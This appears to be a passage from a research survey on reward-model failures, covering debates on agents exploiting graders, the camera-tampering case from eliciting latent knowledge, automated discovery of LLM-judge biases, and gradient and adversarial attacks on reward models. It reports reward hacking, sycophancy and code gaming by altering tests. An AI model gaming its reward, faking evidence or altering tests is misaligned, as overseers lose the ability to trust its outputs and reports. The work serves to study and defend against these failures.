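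The more recent work of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, concerns how far a given amount of preference data can support optimisation. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. The dataset contains $M$ comparisons, each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

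$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term comes from counting the answers in the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those, and the expected maximum of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Increasing the distance budget $K$ helps until it reaches roughly $\ln(pM)$, after which only more data can raise the limit.

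To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, the curve $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$. Growth with $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from the first curve, although $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Returns diminish quickly under either logarithmic curve, and $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the 500-fold increase in data.

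This result describes average quality and gives little assurance against rare failures. The theoretical model treats an answer outside the data as one of unknown, average quality, but a trained network also scores answers unlike any it has seen, and some of those scores may be far too high. The experiment used 128 test prompts with 8,192 answers each, or about a million answers. A failure with a probability of one in a million would have had about a 65% chance of appearing in that pool, and a single appearance would have affected only one prompt and hardly changed the average.

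### Does an agent look for errors in its own values?

In all these experiments, the optimisation comes from outside the policy: a developer selects answers or a training algorithm adjusts weights. An agent that plans also optimises internally. In a common design, one network proposes actions, another predicts their consequences, a value function rates the predicted outcomes, and a search procedure picks the action that leads to the best rating. On one view, this makes the search procedure an adversary of the value function, because a good enough search will find any strange plan that the value function would rate too highly.

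Alex Turner, who wrote the diamond-training plan described in the previous section, thinks this depends on what the agent is trying to do. He criticises designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates, say, how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor aims only for high grades, it will prefer a plan that fools the grader to one that makes diamonds whenever the first plan gets a higher grade.

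He illustrates the difference with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. The first child wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, and the second wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. As the first child comes to understand his mother better, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. He then spends more time near the teacher and a little less on his work. A much more intelligent version of this child might discover that some meaningless scribble on a blackboard makes his model of his mother return an enormous rating. The second child would have no reason to draw the scribble, because drawing it isn't hard work or good behaviour.

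Turner's explanation is the optimiser's curse. Whoever picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and the problem gets worse with more options. Long plans can combine actions in so many ways that some plans are bound to fool any grader people can build. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He adds that a grader for a simpler goal, such as planting flowers or moving one strawberry, would be as easy to exploit as a grader for human values, which suggests to him that the problem is the design rather than the goal.

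Turner argues that an agent that values diamonds would use planning as a tool for getting them. It might compare a few plans and choose the one that looks best, but it would not search all possible plans for the one that most strongly activates its own diamond detector. Its diamond concept can therefore be wrong about unusual cases, as long as it works on the plans the agent actually considers. Turner accepts that this agent can still make serious mistakes by overrating a plan, even though it doesn't search for plans it would overrate. The second child, for example, might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and die because he asked a friend to operate.

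The experiments above don't settle whether Turner is right. Gao and colleagues' policies learned to write overrated answers because the optimisation favoured them, and a policy can learn to do this without having a high score as its goal. Turner's argument explicitly excludes the use of a grader as a source of training feedback. An agent that worked out how its scorer functioned and deliberately exploited it would be much closer to what he warns about. Even that case would support only the warning, and would not show whether an agent that valued diamonds would avoid the errors in its own concept.

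### Whose errors count

Steven Byrnes replies that the conflict hasn't gone away. The programmer wants diamonds as the programmer understands them, but the agent ends up wanting diamonds as the agent understands them. When the two differ, the programmer sees an agent exploiting an edge case, while the agent sees a clever new way to make a great many diamonds. An intelligent agent will try not to be fooled, but it uses its own concept of diamonds to decide what counts as being fooled.

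Byrnes also thinks that Turner's objection applies mainly to simple graders that never change. A grader could compare each plan with a billion stored patterns, so that a few bad ones would do little damage. It could also lower a plan's score for seeming underhand. He thinks people choose plans in roughly this way, by acting on whatever their brains rate highly.

Turner said that part of the disagreement came from his own unclear writing. He objects only when the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent optimises, so his objection doesn't apply to someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun. He still rejects the comparison with people. He expects that a search through every possible plan for the one a person's values rated highest would return garbage, perhaps a plan to lie twitching on the floor. People don't act like that, so he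 concludes that they can't be carrying out such a search.

He illustrates differing concepts by comparing two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one about pink stones and the other about white. He thinks both would still make diamonds if they were vastly more intelligent, whereas an agent that wanted high diamond ratings would not. This seems right when the concepts differ in a detail that the designers don't care about, but it doesn't help otherwise.

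Byrnes's reply is especially hard to answer for boundary failures, because a boundary failure is defined as a mismatch between the agent's concept and the designers'. An agent has good reason to correct a first impression of a plan that differs from its own considered judgement. But it has no similar reason to correct a considered judgement that differs from what its designers meant, unless it also cares what they meant.

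### The diamond factory

Another critic of Turner's argument gives the example of an agent that is only trying to run a diamond factory efficiently. To make as many diamonds as possible, it looks for cheaper production methods, and one of these is to allow more impurities. Suppose, using invented figures, that its concept of a diamond includes stones with up to 5% impurity, its designers would accept only 1%, and it has a million dollars to spend.

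| Impurity | Cost per stone | Stones made | Diamonds by the agent's concept | Diamonds by the designers' concept |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | $20 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1% | $10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | $4 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 |
| 6% | $3 | 333,333 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses 5%, and every stone it makes is a boundary failure. It is not trying to deceive itself or anyone else. It is only cutting costs, but this leads it to the worst stone that still counts, which lies exactly at the edge of its concept.

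Turner answers that such plans exist and the agent may stumble on them, but that it wants to avoid errors, while an agent that maximises a grader's output seeks errors out. The critic doubts that this separates the two designs, and gives the example of a man who wants only to believe that he has diamonds. Before putting electrodes in his brain, the man might study neuroscience to make sure that the person enjoying the belief would really be him. He, too, wants to avoid errors by his own standard. On this view, every goal people give an agent creates a conflict between what they meant and what the agent learned, and no design can remove it. Turner agrees that the argument should cover the whole system of people and machine, but he maintains that his alternative doesn't set the system's parts against each other.

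The critic has the stronger argument, at least in the factory example. A stone with 5% impurity is a diamond by the agent's own standard, so wanting to avoid errors doesn't make the agent reject it. The outcome would be different if the agent were unsure about such stones and treated its doubt as a reason to stick to purer ones or to ask. But valuing diamonds doesn't by itself make an agent do this.

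### What an agent meets in the course of its work

Turner's argument is stronger for inputs that have no ordinary reason to exist, such as a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that would brainwash whoever saw it into wanting to kick puppies. Such sequences may exist, but people are unlikely to come across one without random sampling on a huge scale or a deliberate search. Other inputs, including the impure diamonds, are missing from the training data but bound to turn up because they follow from the way the world works. Similarly, someone who has never seen a video about knitting could predict that such videos exist.

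Whether optimisation favours a particular input can depend on the optimiser. An agent that wanted to write a helpful answer would have no reason to put three spaces between the words, but a policy trained against Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that Wang and colleagues found to favour such spacing, would get more reward for doing so.

People have long argued over a harder example, in which the agent's value function mistakes an imaginary stone for a diamond, and the stone is much easier to make. Those on Turner's side expect the agent to go on making diamonds, because what it learned in training leads it to ask how diamonds form or where to buy them, and the answers help it get diamonds. Making the false stone takes a different process, which the agent would have no reason to investigate unless it were looking for a higher score.

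Opponents reply that a highly capable planner would think of the false stone anyway. People who care about saving lives, for example, have thought of uploading human minds into a computer, although nothing like that happened while evolution was shaping their concern for others. They see uploading as a natural extension of what they value, but in terms of genetic fitness it would be a bizarre exploit, since an uploaded person has no genes.

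Much of this depends on how the agent picks a plan. One of Turner's defenders accepted that an agent optimises its value function if it searches a tree of possible futures and takes the action with the highest predicted value. The false stone is a real danger for that design. He expects capable agents instead to use their planning machinery to find a route to a particular goal, and to reject a result that looks too odd. Nobody in the exchange had an example of a highly capable agent built either way.

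The number of plans an agent considers also matters. If one plan in a million is a trap, an agent that considers three plans has about a 0.0003% chance of encountering one, while an agent that considers a billion will encounter about a thousand. Another objection to Turner is that people consider few plans and still fall for cults and destructive ideologies, some of which they invented themselves. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might encounter dangerous ideas at least as often. In response, Turner raised his estimate of how common such ideas are. He added that most of the human cases involve other people working to make a bad idea attractive.

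### Whether a diamond goal survives reflection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the agent would still be aiming at diamonds by the time it was powerful. Diamond training could leave it with other tastes, such as the liking for cut stones mentioned earlier. To become intelligent, it would also need training on harder tasks, which would add drives such as wanting to understand the world. At some point the agent would notice that its drives conflict and would have to decide what it wants overall.

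Soares thinks that an agent's final goal depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts between its drives, and that a drive's strength is a poor guide to whether it will prevail. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what survives careful thought. Many people who could never kill a crowd of strangers by hand could still order a bombing. After reflecting on this, one of them might decide to care about distant people as much as those nearby, and another might decide to care less about both. Soares expects that an agent trained to pursue diamonds would end up with a goal best satisfied by filling the universe with something other than diamonds.

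Turner answers that the agent chooses its values according to its current goal. If it mainly wants diamonds when it begins to settle its values, it can predict that adopting another goal would lead to fewer diamonds, so it won't adopt one. Its other drives needn't disappear, because they can share resources with the diamond drive. He agrees that training might not produce a strong diamond drive, and he regards this as one of the main ways his plan could fail. He also says he never meant to build an agent that cares only about diamonds, which he considers a badly chosen problem.

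One objection is that reflection is a kind of planning, so the drives most closely tied to planning, such as a drive to do research or gain power, may influence the result more than a drive that was strong when the agent was in front of a diamond. But even if Turner is right that the diamond goal survives, its mistakes survive too. Suppose the factory agent considers tightening its limit on impurities from 5% to 1%. It would judge the change by its current concept, predict that the change would lead to 100,000 diamonds instead of 250,000, and keep the limit at 5%.

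## Deciding whether an unusual case is an error

The stones with 5% impurity in the diamond factory were errors only because the designers had set a limit of 1%. Most target concepts have no such limit, so a judge has to decide whether an unusual case fits the concept. The judge may be a person, a language model or a second reward model. The original reward model's score can't replace this judgment, because boundary failures score high, just as good answers do.

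The judge has a boundary of its own. If $J$ is the set of inputs that the judge accepts, a search reports the cases in $L \setminus J$, while the failures it is meant to find are those in $L \setminus T$. It misses the first of these sets and raises false alarms on the second:

$$(L \cap J) \setminus T, \qquad (L \cap T) \setminus J$$

Both kinds of mistake are most likely on strange inputs, where the judge has the least experience. False alarms can far outnumber the real failures. In a made-up example, suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, of which 20 are failures, and the judge catches 95% of failures but rejects 2% of acceptable answers. It will flag 19 real failures and about 200 acceptable answers.

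### Plain errors, hidden errors and open cases

Sometimes it is obvious whether an unusual case is an error, as with the answers Bukharin and colleagues found that had random text in the middle.

An error is harder to recognize when the judge can't see the relevant fact. *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a system that learns what a burrito is from labelled examples. None of the negative examples contains botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule that fits the labels does not exclude poisoned burritos. A judge who only looks at a poisoned burrito will accept it, but everyone would reject it after a laboratory test. Language models can produce similar cases, such as a program that fails only on an input the reader doesn't think to try. Careful and careless judges disagree about these cases because they know different facts, and more investigation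 leads them to agree.

Investigation doesn't help when it is unsettled whether the target concept covers the case. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of ordinary words "open texture". He asked whether a creature that seemed to be a cat and then grew to a gigantic size should still be called a cat. Examining the animal wouldn't settle the question, because nobody had needed to decide whether a cat could be that big. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related distinction between the core of a rule and its penumbra. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but whether it covers roller skates is unclear.

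A court once had to decide whether a burrito is a sandwich, because the bakery chain Panera wanted to keep a Qdoba restaurant out of its shopping centre. *On burritos, sandwiches, and the law* (Higgins, 2012) discusses the evidence, including a chef's testimony that he knew of no chef or culinary historian who would call a burrito a sandwich. Critics have objected to settling such questions by dictionary, and one also doubted the value of expert witnesses. The court still had to rule for one side. A judge of reward-model outputs that can only answer yes or no will also rule on open cases, and those rulings will look just like its rulings on clear ones.

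A concept can also stop making sense altogether. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI researcher, calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal or reward function break down. One of his examples is the ether, the substance physicists once thought carried light.

An open case is neither a failure nor a success until someone decides, so a search should list it separately instead of counting it towards recall. Disagreement among judges isn't enough to identify one, since judges also disagree about poisoned burritos, which aren't open cases. Disagreement that persists after all the judges have the same facts is a better sign.

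### What people intend and what a procedure would accept

In a comment on the burrito example, Christiano (2016) distinguished two ways to define "burrito" as a target. The first is whatever the designers intend by the word, which leaves them hoping that the system extends the concept to new cases as they would. The second is whatever a stated procedure would identify as a burrito given enough time. People must actually be able to run that procedure, and the designers then only have to hope that the system makes no mistakes about its verdicts.

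Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, felt hopeless about getting a system to learn the target defined by people's intentions. His later work suggests two reasons. First, labelling mistakes favour a system that learns what people would say over one that learns what they mean. Second, predicting the labels may be easy for a system that already predicts human behaviour, whereas a system that uses unfamiliar concepts may need much extra work to translate its knowledge into human terms.

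Eliezer Yudkowsky found this puzzling because extending a concept from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than working out what people could detect, given enough computing power, about every possible poison. He also asked whether the procedure was supposed to be immune to tampering and to poisons its builders had never heard of.

Christiano's case for the procedure depends on how capable the judge must be. He agreed that the judge would be hard to build if it had to be vastly more capable than the system that makes the burritos. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, though he wasn't certain. The judge could examine a plan before the system carried it out and inspect the computation that produced it. It could also check only 1% of cases, so that using 50 times as many resources on each check as on making a burrito would increase total resource use by only half. Checking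 1% of cases may be enough for training, but it would have a 99% chance of missing a single deadly burrito.

The procedural definition is useful to anyone looking for boundary failures because people can test a claimed error by running the procedure for longer. However, under this definition, a poison the procedure could never detect doesn't count as an error.

### What each judge misses

A "gold" reward model, like those used by Gao and colleagues and Bukharin and colleagues, is the cheapest way to check whether an unusual case is an error. Its scores are correct by definition in a synthetic test, but elsewhere it misses any error it shares with the model under examination. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to hedged answers, so using one of them to check another would probably hide much of that problem. A disagreement between two reward models shows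 that at least one is wrong, but on a strange input it may well be the gold model.

Language models can follow written criteria and give reasons, which makes them more flexible judges, but irrelevant cues sway them. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions with an added cue favouring one option, such as a claim that experts recommended it. None reached 91% accuracy on every type of cue.

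They then had a second model review the reasoning of the first, Qwen2.5-72B, before giving a final answer. The model that best resists a cue on its own can be a poor reviewer. When the cue was a claimed majority opinion, Kimi-K2.5 scored 87.5% by itself but only 40% when it reviewed Qwen's reasoning. GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three of the four types of cue. For the fourth, in which the user states a preferred answer, accuracy was 65.5% with no reviewer, 64% with GPT-4o and 89% with GLM-5.

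Wang, Lou and colleagues got the best overall result, 88.4%, by choosing a reviewer for each type of cue. The type must be known in advance, so this method can't help much with errors that nobody has thought of. Using a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee different blind spots either. On a rough measure of behaviour based on five prompts, the Qwen and GPT models were about as similar to each other as models from a single family.

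The target concept comes from people, and only they have the authority to decide open cases. But they are also slow, inconsistent and easy to mislead. When people mistakenly rewarded the robot hand for hovering between the camera and the ball, their mistake became the training signal. An expert with time and instruments could judge better, but examining every candidate this way would be impractical in any search.

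### Searching for errors in the judge

Researchers can also search for a judge's errors. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, automates the discovery of biases in language-model judges. The method starts with a list of seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

A second language model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer to exploit one of these biases while trying to keep it wrong. The judge compares the two answers and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, the method prompts it to explain its mistaken reasoning further, which tends to expose more errors. The teacher uses these explanations to propose new biases, such as a preference for novel information or for answers that copy the source text exactly.

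To check a proposed bias, the teacher uses it to rewrite the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs that each have one correct and one subtly wrong answer. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, the bias is added to the list, and the next round can use it for rewriting.

Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds on seven judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and accepted 14 to 48 biases for each. The rewritten answers raised the error rate on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The rate rose most in mathematics, by 11.1 points, although the judges had originally made the fewest errors there. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges had fewer detectable biases.

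Some of the accepted biases are probably noise, because any increase in the error rate was enough for a bias to be accepted. For the judge Qwen3-8B, a bias called "moral licensing" was accepted when the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. In later rounds, the same judge's error rate on the unaltered pairs was also 37.1%. Other biases had much clearer effects, such as a preference for elaboration, which raised the rate to 46.8%.

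The rewriting could also have turned wrong answers into right ones. But when a separate model compared the two answers in each pair, they agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. That increase is too small to explain the average rise in errors.

Length is a more serious complication. On another benchmark, RewardBench, rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length, the error rate was only 27.9%. A Mistral judge showed the same pattern. Cutting an answer short can also remove the biased content or make the answer worse, so this doesn't prove that length caused most of the rise, but it leaves open how much the other biases contributed.

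### Error rates on JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues used ten biases, all first found in the smallest judge, to build a harder test called JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten biased versions of each JudgeBench item, 6,200 in all, and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B misjudged with the answers in either order. Four human annotators then reviewed these, and removing 163 pairs whose two answers had the same outcome left 1,178.

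| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Error rates rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points. Three of the five judges did worse than chance (the paper's text gives four, but its detailed figures show three). GPT-4o chose the wrong answer about three times out of four. Errors found in a judge with 1.5 billion parameters evidently carry over to far larger models from other companies, so agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

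These rates don't show how often the judges err in normal use, because every item had already misled another language model. That filter also favours questions that were difficult before any rewriting, so the comparison with the full JudgeBench mixes the effects of bias and difficulty. Testing the judges on the unaltered versions of the same items would separate the two.

For ambiguous items, the annotators checked their verdicts against a consensus of three language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were also judges under test. All five judges are older than today's leading models. The results still show that language-model judges have boundary failures and that a search can find hundreds of them.

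### When a search stops finding errors

For Qwen3-8B, the four rounds added 9, 4, 1 and 0 new biases. In their conference poster, Lai and colleagues interpret this levelling off as a sign that the search "gradually exhausts the set of discoverable biases". That is fair if "discoverable" means discoverable by this teacher, with these answers and this starting list, but we can infer little from it about the full set of biases that the judge has.

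Suppose the method can reach $N$ biases and each round finds a fraction $f$ of those still unfound. The number of new biases in round $t$ is then

$$N f (1-f)^{t-1}$$

With $N = 14$ and $f = 0.64$, the formula gives 9.0, 3.2, 1.2 and 0.4, close to the observed counts. The formula doesn't include the number of biases that the method cannot reach, so the curve would flatten the same way whether there were none or many.

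Other results in the paper suggest that any single run misses some biases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search accepted 9 biases with one teacher, 19 with another and 29 with a third. In a single round on another benchmark, it found 12 biases in a Mistral judge with a quarter of the data and 27 with all of it. Some of the variation may arise because teachers divide the same errors into more or fewer biases, and a lax acceptance rule adds false discoveries. But if the first run had found everything, changing the teacher or adding data should have turned up almost nothing new.

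### The guarded diamond

All of this assumes that a good enough judge could tell a failure from a success. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the evidence is false. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions with the highest predicted rating.

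The search might find a way to stop thieves, but it might also find a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show a false picture. The video would then look perfect, so any judge that relied on it, whether a person, a language model or a gold reward model, would approve. Such a plan belongs to $(L \cap J) \setminus T$, the failures that a search misses because its judge accepts them.

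More cameras or other sensors can help. Christiano recounted a story he heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a robot that learned to recognise when a block was in a slot and then tried to make that happen. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the camera as if it were inside. He recalled that adding the robot's joint positions to its input fixed the problem.

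Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system that is guarding it.

Their main reply is to train an extra part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" To forecast the false picture correctly, the predictor must have taken account of the tampering, so its internal state should in some sense reflect that the camera is wrong. Developers would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

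However, two very different reporters would pass this training. One is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's inferences into human terms, and the other is a human simulator, which estimates what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
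| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two situations can supply reliable labels, and in those situations the answers are identical. If a fake picture ever fools a labeller, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the labeller's mistake.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, offered prizes for ways to get the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and gives counterexamples to the main approaches. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on the video. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit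 the video.

Another proposal used a series of cases in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the human simulator's answer flips from "no" to "yes", although the event has hardly changed. Developers could penalise such jumps. However, a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect on the meaning, and the direct translator's answers would then jump too. These counterexamples show that a method could fail, which is the standard the centre set itself, but not how often it would fail in practice.

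Some experiments are encouraging. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned the diamond story into datasets. A simple classifier, trained on the predictor's internal state using only trusted cases, sometimes distinguished real successes from faked ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gave a language model an "honest persona" that reported, with 96% detection accuracy, fictional reward-model biases the model had learned to exploit. The paper acknowledges that some of this accuracy may come from shortcuts in the training data. Researchers had also planted these biases, and knowledge that a model acquires on its own may be harder to draw out.

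Even a perfect translator might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?* argues that with some reasonable predictor designs, the answer would be "yes" wherever the diamond was, even though the plan contained enough information to locate it. This could happen if the predictor could forecast the camera image without keeping track of the diamond. The translator would then have no knowledge of the theft to pass on.

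## Searching for failures by optimising the model's score

A judge can assess only the cases that a search finds. Scoring every possible input is the surest way to avoid missing any, and it is practical for very short answers.

### Scoring every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) recorded how ten reward models scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of one. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and models built on Gemma have about 256,000, including foreign words, emoji, fragments of computer code and several kinds of blank space. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine were in the top twenty of a public leaderboard.

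The reward models differed a lot, even when they came from the same developer. One gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "sonder" (a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own), and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. Another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code.

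People disagree about what the greatest thing is, so a complete list of scores is not enough to identify a model's errors. As a human standard, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million pairwise comparisons of Wikipedia topics by visitors to a website. They reworded the question to suit the site's roughly 7,500 topics. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between the visitors and a reward model, and 0.55 between two reward models (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). One reward model ranked "Sports bra" first. Visitors ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher.

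The search also found errors in the opposite direction. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect this comes from training against harmful answers, because mentions of such groups are common in the rejected examples. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, but a gap that large is hard to explain by sampling.

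Scoring every possible answer is impractical for all but the shortest answers. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a computer that scores 1,000 answers a second would need about four minutes to score every one-token answer to a single prompt, two years for every two-token answer and more than 500,000 years for every three-token answer.

### Following the score uphill

To find longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts with some text and uses the network's gradients to estimate which token swaps would change the score most. It tries some of the promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. On the smallest of the ten reward models, the best one-token answers had scored about 4.6. The search soon found answers of two or three tokens that scored about 9.4, by adding formatting marks to a capitalised word. Those answers may be acceptable, but nobody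 could have predicted their scores from the one-token results.

Following the score can find a failure in far fewer attempts than random guessing. Suppose a failure requires ten particular tokens in a row, and each position has 100 candidates. Random guessing would need around $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, attempts. If each correct token raises the score a little, a search can settle the positions one at a time, in at most 1,000 attempts. But if the score doesn't change until all ten tokens are right, following it is no better than guessing.

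Another weakness of optimising the score is that good answers also score high. Bukharin and colleagues deliberately overoptimised a policy by training it against a reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The policy still mostly wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Only 1.34% of its attempts on test prompts were failures in the strict sense of the first section, scoring above average on the reward model and very low on the gold scorer.

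### Using a second reward model to steer

Their attack, which they call Adv-RM, adds a second reward model to steer the policy away from good answers. With $r_1$ for the reward model under attack and $r_2$ for the second one, the attack trains a policy $\pi$ to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_1(x,y) > \tau(x)$$

The first term rewards answers that the target scores highly, and the second penalises answers that the other reward model also scores highly. If an answer falls below the threshold $\tau(x)$, again the starting policy's average score, the policy gets a much lower reward.

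Each part of the formula rules out a different useless result. In the made-up example below, both models' scores average 0, and the threshold is 0.

| Answer | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_1 - r_2$ | $r_1 - 10\,r_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good answer that the target likes even more | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Bad answer that the target accepts | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Bad answer that both models reject | −3 | −8 | 5 | 77 |

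With equal weights and the threshold, the search would pick the good answer, because the two models disagree about how good it is. With $\lambda = 10$, it picks the bad answer that the target accepts. Without the threshold, it would pick the answer that both models reject, which isn't a failure of the target. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. Strict success fell from 92.9% to 16.4% when they used equal weights, and to zero when they removed the threshold.

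The first test of Adv-RM used a synthetic setting, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on its labels. Adv-RM succeeded by the strict standard on all 128 test prompts, keeping the most promising of four attempts at each. Two older methods of attacking text classifiers, one that swaps in synonyms and one that rewrites the style, never met that standard, even with 50 attempts per prompt.

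Next, they attacked three leading reward models. They had no gold scorer for these, so they used the looser, pairwise standard from the first section. According to human judges, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% against one with 340 billion. The paper's introduction gives "over 80%", which slightly overstates the result for the largest model. Ordinary overoptimisation succeeded 18% to 24% of the time. The judges compared only about 50 pairs for each method, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

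The measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. For the 70-billion-parameter model, human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks, while a language model with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24%.

### What disagreement between reward models reveals

Some developers penalise answers on which several reward models disagree, on the theory that disagreement indicates a bad or unfamiliar answer. Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 among ordinary answers from the starting policy, but −0.70 among answers from the attack. The method may explain part of the second correlation, since the attack looks for answers that the second model scores very low, and that model had learned from the gold model's labels. Still, the comparison suggests that extreme disagreement is a useful sign of a failure, while mild disagreement is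 mostly noise.

To retrain the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues made about 1,000 new pairs, each with an attack as the rejected answer and an ordinary good answer as the chosen one. After two rounds of retraining, their attack no longer worked, and developers could train a policy against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before the policy's answers got worse. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

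Adding more than about 1,000 of these pairs made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety in the attacks. Each of the three leading models had its own typical weakness. The Skywork model, for example, gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. A search can therefore return thousands of failures that follow only a few patterns.

### Errors that both reward models share

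Adv-RM searches only for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any bad answer that both score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and later results suggest that it matters in practice.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replaced the second reward model with a classifier called the Auditor. It reads the reward model's internal state and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. An attacking policy $H$, the Hacker, is trained against both:

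$$\max_{H}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) + \lambda_A \ln A(x,y) - \beta_H D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]$$

The middle term is close to zero when the Auditor classifies an answer as genuine and strongly negative when it flags the answer as a likely trick. The last term keeps the Hacker close to the starting policy, so that it searches for failures in plausible language. The Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's new tricks. Later, in ordinary training, it reduces the reward for any answer it flags.

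Beigi and colleagues compared this method with others on two kinds of plausible error. Sycophancy here means dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by writing in the expected outputs or altering the tests. These are the results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B:

| How the policy was trained | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 3.8% |
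| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on Adv-RM's attacks | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's attacks | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor reduces suspicious rewards | 36.4% | 18.4% |

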